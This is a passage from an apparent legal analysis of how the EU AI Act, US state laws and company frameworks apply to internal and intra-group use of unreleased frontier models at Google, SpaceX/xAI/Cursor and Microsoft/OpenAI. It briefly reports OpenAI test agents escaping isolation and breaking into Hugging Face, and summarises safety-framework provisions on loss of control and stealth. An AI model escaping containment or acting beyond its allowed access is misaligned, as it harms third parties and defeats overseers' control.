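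The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. To separate them, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which has a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He infers that both scale and purpose matter. Training models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting would probably count as scientific research, as would training small models to understand how neural networks compute. Work to fix weaknesses in current systems or to use computer chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

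Pistillo doubts how far this comparison goes. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data-protection regulation does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Purpose is uncertain too, since a company may later build a product on a theoretical discovery. The wording of Article 2(6), "AI systems or AI models", may also leave a loophole that exempts a purely scientific system even if it contains an ordinary commercial model. These doubts hardly help a developer whose staff use a frontier model for everyday work, but they may matter more within a corporate group. If a research company trains a model solely for science and its sister company uses it to improve a product, science is no longer the model's only purpose.

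The other objection comes from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo answers that this covers work done on a model but not work the model does. In his view, the exclusion ends when the developer puts the system into service, even if only its own staff use it. Article 2(8) also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

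Testing and use can overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of releasing several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff during late-stage training, for "provisional internal use and evaluation". More and more employees adopted them. The earliest trials probably fell within the Article 2(8) exclusion, while routine work with a later snapshot looks like putting a system into service, but the Act doesn't specify when one becomes the other. The exclusion can also cover dangerous work. OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests of July 2026 were meant to take place in isolation, but agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Similar tests of an unreleased model in the EU would probably qualify for the exclusion, at least until the agents escaped.

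### Transfers between companies with one parent

The definitions of provider, deployer and supply do not mention corporate groups. The closest official guidance on supply is the 2022 *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. Under that guidance, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in the product after it has been manufactured. The agreement can be oral, and the product need not be physically handed over.

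On that approach, a transfer between two companies with the same parent can be supply, because they are separate legal persons and permission to run a model is a right in that model, even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. This holds even if the sister company pays nothing. The *Blue Guide* describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a group company that provides a model to its sister company's engineers is acting in such a context.

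One argument against this reading is that, in everyday language, a company does not put something on a market by giving it to a sister company. Another is that EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one "undertaking", and its ban on restrictive agreements does not apply to agreements between them. But the AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" or other body, which points to the individual company. The *Blue Guide* is also not binding, and the Commission did not write it for software that changes every week. It refers to products that have passed the manufacturing stage, so sending an unfinished model to a sister company for further training would probably not be supply.

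The *Blue Guide* states that a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, although some EU laws cover such products anyway. The AI Act covers own-use systems, through the words "for own use" in Article 3(11), but has no equivalent for models. This counts against Pistillo's broader argument that a provider already places a model on the market when it supplies the model for its own business.

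A company's "own use" probably does not include use by a sister company, since "own" refers to the person supplying the system. This makes little difference for systems, because the Act covers the system whether the sister counts as part of the developer or as a separate deployer. If the sister is a separate deployer in the EU, a developer that gives it an internal system is supplying that system for first use, which also counts as putting it into service.

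Whether a corporate group counts as one provider matters more for models than for systems. If each company is separate, the developer places the model on the market when it first supplies it to a sister company in the EU. The exception for internal processes would then be hard to claim, because the sister company is not using its own model. If the whole group counts as one provider, both the model and the system belong to that provider. Recital 97 still treats the model as placed on the market once the group puts the system into service, but the exception could cover internal work anywhere in the group, subject to the recital's sentence on systemic risk.

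A developer could combine these readings to argue that its sister company is too close for a transfer to be supply, yet separate enough that the sister company's system is not the developer's "own". The model would then not reach the market by either route. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since it relies on treating the two companies as one person for the first rule and as two for the second.

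The Act still applies when a model reaches the EU through a company outside it. According to the European Commission, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU to another company, which builds it into a system and puts that system into service in the EU, the model is then considered placed on the Union market and the original developer is its provider. If the developer has excluded EU use "in a clear and unequivocal way", the other company becomes the provider instead. Within a group, a developer could therefore pass the provider's duties to a sister company by forbidding EU use, although the prohibition would be hard to call unequivocal if their common parent expected everyone to ignore it.

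### One company trains, another brands, a third uses

In a corporate group, a research company may train the model, a product company may put its name on the system and an operating company may use it. Their roles under the Act then depend on who acts for whom. The table assumes that supply between group companies counts as supply under the Act and that the system goes into service in the EU.

| Arrangement | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
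|---|---|---|---|
| The research company trains a model on its own account, and the product company builds and brands the system | Research company | Product company | Operating company |
| The product company has the research company train the model for it, then builds and brands the system | Product company | Product company | Operating company |
| The research company also builds the system, which runs on its servers for the operating company's staff | Research company | Research company | Operating company |
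| The research company builds the system and only its own staff use it | Research company, under Recital 97 | Research company | Research company |
| The research company, outside the EU, clearly forbids EU use, but the product company builds the system and offers it there anyway | Product company | Product company | Operating company |

The first two arrangements can look identical from outside. The European Commission treats a company as the provider if it has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market itself. A parent that pays a subsidiary to train models could therefore be the provider of those models, with the subsidiary only a contractor. But a parent may fund a subsidiary that decides for itself what to build, so ownership and funding do not determine who acts on whose behalf. Contracts, control of the project and the name on the model would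 all be relevant, though the name may point to the wrong company because groups often let one company own a trademark and the others use it.

The guidelines' only example of joint development is a consortium for which different people or organisations develop a model. The provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Sister companies that train a model together could rely on this example by analogy, but none of the Commission's examples involves a parent, subsidiary or sister company.

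To count as a deployer, a company must use the system "under its authority". An operating company that decides what its staff do with the system meets that description, even if the research company runs the computers. If a few of the operating company's engineers join the research company's team and follow that team's instructions, the research company may be the deployer of the system they use.

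Further training by a sister company does not usually change who provides the model. If the sister does the work on the developer's behalf, the result is still the developer's model. If the sister does it on its own behalf, the European Commission would normally treat the sister as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the sister would have to use more than 10^26. Control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the sister made the change. A sister company with its own copy is therefore more likely to count as a separate modifier than one that sends instructions to the developer's servers.

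### What the Code of Practice asks before market placement

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter that explains how providers of models with systemic risk can comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including before it reaches the market. Under Measure 4.2, they will continue to develop, supply or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, and Kwon and Casper warn that this could let a developer treat internal environments as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

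Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must also give the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The company must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained new tools. The list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to automate AI research.

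Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office will receive little information about a model that stays inside the company. It would get the signatory's safety framework, which describes procedures at a high level, and reports of serious incidents, but not a Model Report. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which most internal models in working use count as placed on the market. If they do, the developer should file a Model Report before giving its staff access. Kwon and Casper may still be right about what companies will do, since a developer that sees internal use as outside the market will not think it has to file one.

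The provider is the company that needs to sign the Code, because signing is a way to show compliance with a provider's duties. A parent's signature would not obviously bind a subsidiary that trains and markets models under its own name, or protect that subsidiary in an investigation. If a group signs under its brand alone, it may be unclear which company made the promises. Which company signs matters less for risk assessment, because the Code defines "use" of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". A signatory should therefore consider what a sister company does with the model, even if that company has not signed.

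### Enforcement and what remains undecided

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, order a recall from the market and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If a provider follows the Code, the Commission will focus on checking that the provider adheres to it, and may reduce a fine because of that adherence. Other providers must explain how else they comply, and can expect more questions.

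Dividing roles between sister companies may also affect who supervises their AI systems. The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office monitors a system that contains a general-purpose model when the same provider is responsible for both. If a research company provides the model and its sister company provides the system, then on a literal reading national authorities would supervise the system instead.

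Article 101 of the Act allows fines on providers of up to 3 per cent of "their" annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines do not specify whose turnover counts, but "their" most naturally means the individual provider's. Article 99, on fines for other breaches, refers instead to an "undertaking". The Court of Justice has based the maximum fine under the EU's data-protection regulation on a whole group's turnover, but that regulation, like Article 99, refers to undertakings.

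A research company with €40 million in turnover would face a cap of €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €1.2 million. If it belonged to a group with €200 billion in turnover and the Commission could use that figure, the cap would be €6 billion. A group could therefore lower its maximum fine by making a small subsidiary the provider, unless the Commission showed that the parent was the real provider or persuaded the Court to count the group's turnover.

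No authority or court has decided whether opening an internal system to staff places its model on the market, or whether a frontier model can ever qualify for the exception for internal processes. Nor has any ruled on whether a transfer between sister companies is supply under the Act, or on whose turnover determines the maximum fine. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The guidelines could address corporate groups but would not bind the Court of Justice.

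The Commission would probably have to start any case on internal use through its own investigation. Companies that build systems on another provider's model can complain to the AI Office about that provider, but no other company builds on a model that never leaves its developer. If the developer shares the model only with a sister company, the sister company could complain, but it would be accusing a company with the same owner.

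## Use across a corporate group: Google DeepMind and others

Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses its AI models well beyond the laboratory that trains them. Google's data-centre engineers, chip designers and programmers have benefited from models or systems that the public did not yet have, and so have sister companies that run taxis and design drugs. The American state laws and the EU AI Act place duties on individual legal persons, but Alphabet manages its AI work across several of them.

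### The companies behind the name

Alphabet Inc., the listed parent, owns Google LLC, which runs the search engine, the advertising business and the cloud service. It also owns businesses outside Google, which its financial reports call Other Bets. These include Google LLC's sister companies Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, a London company that designs drugs.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it is a unit, not a single company. Google bought DeepMind Technologies Limited, a London start-up, in 2014. In April 2023 Alphabet combined it with Google Brain, a research team inside Google, under one chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The reorganization gave researchers in London and California the same management and projects, but not, by itself, the same legal employer.

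According to its published accounts, the London company's income has come from other companies in the group, which pay it for research and development. In contract research, the customer usually owns the results. If Alphabet follows that pattern, Google LLC or another group company owns the models and the London company is a contractor. The payments alone do not prove this, because the companies could have agreed on any division of ownership.

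Ownership would not determine which company owes the legal duties, and the answer could differ between the EU and California. Suppose Google LLC pays the London company to train a model and then sells it as Gemini, Google's brand for its general-purpose models. In the EU, Google LLC would be the provider, because it had the model developed and marketed it under its own name. In California, the frontier developer is the person who trained the model. That could be the London company, or both companies if engineers from each worked on the same training run.

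Whichever company in the group is the developer, it counts as a large developer under the state laws because they include its affiliates' revenue. Lundy puts Alphabet's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at nearly $120 billion in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, far above the annual threshold of $500 million.

### AlphaEvolve and the transfer of results

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and selection. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May of that year, Google's data centres had already spent over a year using a rule it produced for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. The rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. VentureBeat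 explains that it finds work for machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have others to spare.

Google's chip designers used AlphaEvolve too. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the company's AI chips, and the designers checked the change and put it into a forthcoming chip. According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve also made one of the operations used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A year later Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage for each request by 20 per cent. By then the company was also offering the system to other businesses through Google Cloud. Google measured all these savings itself.

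In the Borg case, Google's data centres received code, and the engineers who installed it did not need access to any model. Google DeepMind emphasises that people can read and debug the code. If the laboratory gave similar code to Waymo, it would be sharing a model's output without making the model available, so this would not be deployment under the state laws even if Waymo were a third party. Such a transfer could still matter a great deal. For over a year, code from an AI system that Google had not announced helped allocate work across one of the world's largest collections of computers.

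The state laws would apply to the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve, not to AlphaEvolve as a system. It is unclear whether those models would have qualified as frontier models, because the Borg rule dates from before May 2024, when Google's models may well have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Gemini 4 Argon inside Google

Gemini 4 Argon is a clearer example of staff using an unreleased frontier model. In July 2026, according to Lundy, Gemini 4 was still in pre-training, the first large stage of training. On September 30, Google's chief AI architect announced the model as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using it. The wider release came on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

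Employees therefore had Argon at least 13 days before the general public. If the pre-training run in July produced Argon, they cannot have had the finished model for much more than two months before the announcement. Argon's performance is close to that of the other leading models, so we infer that it passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The internal work went well beyond testing. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* describes a team of Argon agents that analysed performance data from Google's entire infrastructure, then found and applied memory savings by themselves, freeing more than 300 tebibytes (roughly 330,000 gigabytes). Other agents were translating old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. One project covered the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, which has more than 800,000 lines.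 Google audits and tests such rewrites before using them. Google's staff ran the unreleased Argon model themselves and its agents changed working systems, whereas with AlphaEvolve's Borg rule the data centres had received only finished code.

Some outsiders also had early access. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google limited the first release to vetted cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government access. StartupCafe adds that trusted security specialists and Google's internal teams would get Argon without the usual restrictions on its cyber capabilities. Google relaxed its safeguards according to the user's role, so some outsiders had fewer restrictions than its ordinary customers.

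The experts' access may have counted as deployment and triggered California's transparency report requirement. Google planned to collect feedback from testers, which supports applying the exception for evaluating a model. But an expert who uses Argon mainly to find and repair flaws in a bank's software is using it for the bank's purposes. If that access was deployment, any dispute over affiliates matters only for the period before the access began.

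During that earlier period, the phrase "Google employees" raises a legal problem. Suppose Google LLC is the developer and an engineer in Munich works for a German subsidiary. She may have the same manager, security rules and access to Argon as a colleague in California, but her employer is an affiliate. If affiliates are third parties, letting her use the model for everyday coding is deployment, though few people at Google would think of it that way. The strict reading of the state laws is harder to defend on practical grounds here than in any other case of affiliate use.

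### Waymo, Isomorphic Labs and specialised models

Waymo and Isomorphic Labs are more clearly separate from Google DeepMind, and both have built products on its models. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic jointly developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. When they published it in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial work. Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and made the weights available to academics on request. Meanwhile, its sister company Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for sale, a commercial use that Google denied to everyone else.

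Isomorphic could reply that it helped develop AlphaFold 3 and was using its own work. Waymo's case is different. In February 2026 it presented a driving simulator that it had built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025 and at first gave access only to a small group of academics and creators. A consumer version followed in January 2026. Adapting the model would have taken time, so Waymo probably had it while outside access was still limited.

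| Model or system | Developer | User | What outsiders had at the time | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, May to November 2024 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Isomorphic Labs | A website for non-commercial use | No, it is specialised and used far less computing power |
| AlphaEvolve, until May 2025 | Google DeepMind | Google's data-centre, chip and Gemini teams | Nothing | Uncertain, since it depends on the Gemini models inside it |
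| Genie 3, until February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Waymo | A small preview, then a consumer version | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon, until October 13, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Thousands of Google employees | Nothing, then access for vetted experts and the US government | Almost certainly |

The best-documented use of an unreleased frontier model took place within Google, while the transfers to sister companies involved more specialised models. Alphabet's structure would not prevent the group from giving Waymo or Isomorphic an unreleased Gemini model. Both companies would have a use for one, because drug designers and self-driving car engineers write a lot of code.

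### What Google's safety framework covers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the rules that Google would apply to such a transfer. Version 3.1, published on April 17, defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal deployment as a release "restricted to Google employees". It does not define "Google", name the legal entity that makes the commitments, or mention Alphabet, Waymo or Isomorphic.

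*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that version 3.1 of the framework refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The new wording makes it clear that a Google Cloud engineer is an internal user even though she does not work for the laboratory. Waymo's status is less clear, but the more natural reading is that it is outside Google, because its staff do not usually call themselves Google employees and Alphabet reports the two businesses separately. On that reading, giving Waymo an unreleased Gemini model would be an external deployment.

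That classification would change what Google has to do. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability. At a "critical capability level", a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. Some levels concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others concern a model that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. The table shows the consequences of each reading for a new model.

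| Google's commitment | Waymo is outside Google | Waymo is part of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model for dangerous capabilities before giving access | Yes, for the first external deployment, unless Google accepts it as low-risk | Not required before internal access |
| Add safeguards against misuse if the model reaches a misuse level | Yes | No |
| Add safeguards if the model reaches a level for AI research or loss of control | Yes | Only if the internal use is high-risk |
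| Protect the weights if the model reaches a critical level | Yes | Yes |

The low-risk exception could cover some transfers within the corporate group. It is for small, private releases to particular outside groups, and Google's example is a handful of trusted testers. A trial by one Waymo team might qualify, but access for the whole workforce would be hard to call small. "The appropriate governance function" makes the decision, but Google does not identify it. The GovAI commentary criticises the governance section for this omission, which leaves readers unable to tell who has the power to stop a deployment.

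Google says it requires fewer safeguards against misuse by its own staff because its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are sufficient at current capability levels. The same reasoning could apply to Waymo's staff if they had passed the same checks and used the model on Google's systems. It would be much weaker if Waymo did its own vetting and kept a copy of the weights on its own servers.

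The framework's high-risk internal deployments include building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini training is close to the second. At Waymo, the same kind of work would be an external deployment, so it would need safeguards if the model had reached the relevant level. But if Waymo's staff are neither "Google employees" nor people at an entity "outside of Google", neither definition covers them. Similarly, an affiliate's use can be neither deployment nor internal use under the state laws.

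According to the GovAI commentary, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, while Google seems to rely on its main framework. The commentary tentatively welcomes Google's approach, on the grounds that a separate document was unnecessary. But SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and to enforce that duty, California's Attorney General would have to decide which company "Google" refers to.

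Treating Waymo as internal could also reduce what the state learns. California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Google schedules its main assessment before a model's first external deployment. For internal use, its framework commits it to periodic assessments of loss of control once a model reaches a certain level of stealth and situational awareness, and to a review before high-risk internal uses of models at the relevant levels. If Google gave Waymo a model below those levels as an internal deployment, it might have little to summarise. That would be hard to reconcile with SB 53's separate requirement that the framework address catastrophic risk from internal use.

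### One management or separate companies

Supporters of a group-wide boundary can argue that Alphabet works as one organisation in the ways that matter for safety. It sets common security rules and can cut off a sister company that breaks them. Senior people also hold posts in several parts of the group, such as Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, and Jeff Dean, who is chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research.

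Google was also transferring 90 safety specialists from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its public policy and lobbying division, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). The team tests Gemini models for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together. After the transfer, a definition of internal deployment limited to Google DeepMind would exclude part of the laboratory's own safety process.

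But the same transfer shows that divisions matter even inside Google. Several members of the team worried that the move would reduce their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, replied that they would keep their access to DeepMind and its computing infrastructure. Staff at Waymo or Isomorphic would be further removed from DeepMind, because they have a different employer and quite possibly use different systems.

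Opponents of a group-wide boundary can argue that companies in a group are kept separate to divide responsibility and liability. Waymo, for example, hires its own staff, signs its own contracts and is responsible for its own accidents. If a Waymo employee leaked a model, someone harmed by the leak could sue Waymo, but could not normally claim Google's assets just because Alphabet owns both companies. A group that uses separate companies to limit its liability has a weak claim to be treated as a single company when that determines whether it has a duty to disclose.

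Outside investors strengthen this objection. Waymo and Isomorphic have both raised money from investors other than Alphabet, so a model that makes either company more valuable also benefits people who own no part of Google. The directors of a partly owned sister company may also have to put its interests ahead of the laboratory's, as the directors of an outside firm with a licence would.

There is a strong case for treating Google LLC and the London DeepMind company as one, because they share management and appear to train models together. In New York and Illinois, they could count as a single developer under the language about persons acting in concert. The case is much weaker for Waymo, which uses the laboratory's models in its own business. Isomorphic could plausibly be a co-developer of AlphaFold 3, but helping to build that model would not make it a developer of Gemini.

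### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, combined with his AI developer xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and now calls the AI business SpaceXAI. The social network X is also part of SpaceX. SpaceX presents its rocket, social network and frontier AI businesses as one company, whereas Alphabet keeps its taxi and drug businesses in companies outside Google.

The legal effect depends on whether xAI still exists as a separate entity, which the word "combined" does not make clear. If SpaceX absorbed it completely, a rocket engineer who uses an unreleased version of Grok, xAI's model, works for the developer, and her use is internal under every reading of the state laws. If xAI exists as a subsidiary, she works for its parent, and the dispute over affiliates applies to her as it would to a Waymo engineer.

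SpaceX then bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for writing code. It announced the $60 billion purchase in June 2026, and the deal closed on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Fortune quotes a June statement by SpaceX that SpaceXAI had already been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for several months. Cursor's access to that unfinished model probably fell within the exception for developing a model, and in New York and Illinois the two companies might have counted as one developer if the model was large enough.

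The purchase matters more for a model that Cursor had no part in training. Suppose SpaceXAI had given Cursor's programmers an unreleased Grok for their everyday work on August 13. This would have been deployment on any reading, because Cursor was still an independent company. On August 15, SpaceXAI could have argued that the same use was internal to the group, even though the programmers, their computers and the risks would not have changed. If affiliates are third parties, the purchase makes no difference as long as Cursor remains a separate company.

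OpenAI, by contrast, decided to end Cursor's access to its models because of the change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on August 28, announced that OpenAI would end Cursor's contract, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime. This excluded Cursor from Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

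OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner. It did not accuse Cursor, which it had worked with for nearly four years, of breaking any rules. But it said that X had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI therefore judged the whole group by the conduct of two of its members. It also had a commercial motive, since SpaceX and OpenAI sell competing coding tools. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as a sign that companies are using access to models to compete.

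OpenAI's contract expressly covered a change of owner, which the state laws' definitions of deployment do not. A developer that shares unreleased models with another firm could use a similar clause to stop access when that firm joins a different group. But the clause controls only what the developer supplies to that firm. IDC notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by connecting their own accounts, because those programmers are themselves OpenAI's customers.

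## Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's models

OpenAI cannot drop Microsoft as easily as it could drop Cursor, a customer whose contract allowed OpenAI to cancel. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), and it holds a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Under terms that the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft also had rights to models that OpenAI never intended to release. The companies have published summaries of their agreements but not the contracts, so any account of Microsoft's rights relies heavily on the wording of a few short announcements.

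### The licence before October 2025

In September 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Other firms could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), but only Microsoft could have the underlying model. OpenAI had opened the API to selected users three months earlier, so outsiders were already using the model that Microsoft licensed. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the original partnership agreement more broadly, as an exclusive licence to the intellectual property (IP) behind OpenAI's models and certain other offerings.

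When the companies revised their partnership in January 2025, Microsoft said it had rights through 2030 to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as Copilot. Microsoft mentioned no other use and did not distinguish between released and unreleased models. Even a licence limited to products can lead to early access, because a company that wants a new model in its product on launch day needs the model before launch.

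Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build more computing capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI could then train a model on machines that Microsoft did not run, and Microsoft would depend on OpenAI to hand the model over.

### The terms of October 2025

On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft as part of the reorganisation that turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft (2025) filed a copy of the announcement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Several of the agreement's terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

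The agreement set different limits for different kinds of IP:

| Kind of IP | Microsoft's rights | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Yes, including models that OpenAI builds after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | 2032 |
| Research IP, meaning confidential methods for developing models and systems | Yes | When the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first |
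| Model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology | Yes, as "non-Research IP" | No separate date |
| Consumer hardware | No | Not applicable |

OpenAI cited "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. Microsoft therefore had contractual rights to models that OpenAI planned to keep for itself.

Holding those rights does not mean that Microsoft was using such models. An unexercised licence does not change who is using a model, so most of the published definitions would still count the model as internally deployed. But the licence meant that OpenAI could not always decide alone whether a model would stay internal.

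It is less clear whether an internal model's weights are research IP. After giving its example, OpenAI wrote that "beyond that" research IP does not include architecture, weights or the related code. "Beyond that" could mean "apart from internal models", in which case all of an internal model, including its weights, would be research IP, and Microsoft would lose its rights to the model by 2030 at the latest. It could also mean that weights are never research IP, whatever the model's purpose. Microsoft would then keep its rights to an internal model's weights, presumably until 2032, even after losing its rights to the methods behind the model.

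The narrower interpretation, under which Microsoft loses the weights by 2030, fits the text better. It would be odd to list internal models as research IP while excluding the weights, which a model needs to run. The difference matters only once the research term ends, because both interpretations give Microsoft rights to the weights until then.

### Rights without a delivery schedule

Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's IP does not by itself oblige OpenAI to deliver it. The October announcement did not specify whether OpenAI had to send Microsoft a copy of the weights or could provide access through an interface. It also set no deadline for delivery and did not specify whether Microsoft could ask for unfinished versions, or for "helpful-only" copies without the usual refusals. In January 2025, Microsoft had referred to its "access to OpenAI's IP", which suggests a practical arrangement as well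 as legal permission. But that arrangement could be limited to letting Microsoft's engineers send requests to OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft's corporate group includes LinkedIn and the programming platform GitHub. The announcement did not mention whether these subsidiaries could use the licensed models. If they could, an unreleased model might pass from OpenAI to Microsoft and then to its affiliates.

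Microsoft's permitted uses seem to have gone beyond Copilot. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to computing thresholds, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If the thresholds were ceilings, they would have left Microsoft plenty of room. They also suggest that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to build other models, as well as put finished models into products.

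### The February statement and the April amendment

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the announcements did not change their October 2025 terms. Under the statement, Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its access to IP "across OpenAI models and products", and the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it stayed the same. The statement did not mention research IP by name, but if all the October terms were unchanged, Microsoft still had its rights to internal models.

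The companies may not have agreed on what those terms meant. The joint statement said the agreements had always contemplated collaborations like the one with Amazon. In March, however, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud could breach the existing contract. If the companies disagreed about a commercial term worth billions, their public summaries are a weak guide to the details of research IP.

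OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

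The end of exclusivity does not reduce what Microsoft may use. SiliconANGLE notes that the change allows OpenAI to make technology-sharing agreements with other companies. These agreements could also cover unreleased models, so the same question could arise for several licensees at once.

### Whether the research IP term survived

Press reports generally agree that the amendment removed the AGI clause, but they describe different clauses. For The Decoder, it was the provision that secured Microsoft's IP rights until OpenAI reached AGI. Verdict describes a provision that would have let OpenAI stop its payments to Microsoft at that point. Foley infers the removal from the new wording on payments. All of them could be right about something, because AGI affected at least five of the October terms:

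| October 2025 term that depended on AGI | What the companies announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's IP rights are exclusive | The licence is non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's API is exclusive to Azure | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress |
| Microsoft has rights to research IP | Nothing |
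| Computing thresholds apply to models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP | Nothing |

The April announcement therefore replaced the AGI condition for exclusivity and payments. It did not specify whether Microsoft still has rights to research IP or whether the expert panel still has any function.

There are reasons to think the rights survived. The companies called the new agreement an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change. Microsoft would also have had little reason to give up access to OpenAI's research methods for nothing, although the end of its own payments to OpenAI might have been part of the deal. If the companies removed AGI from the contract completely, the research term could have continued with 2030 as its only end date.

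On the other hand, the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and they described the remaining licence as one for "models and products". In October, OpenAI had listed research IP separately from models and products, so a licence for those two alone might no longer cover internal models. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 30, refers to rights to OpenAI's IP, "including models and infrastructure", for integration into Microsoft's products, and does not mention research there. But Microsoft used nearly the same phrase in January 2025, so it may be standard wording that nobody revised to address research IP.

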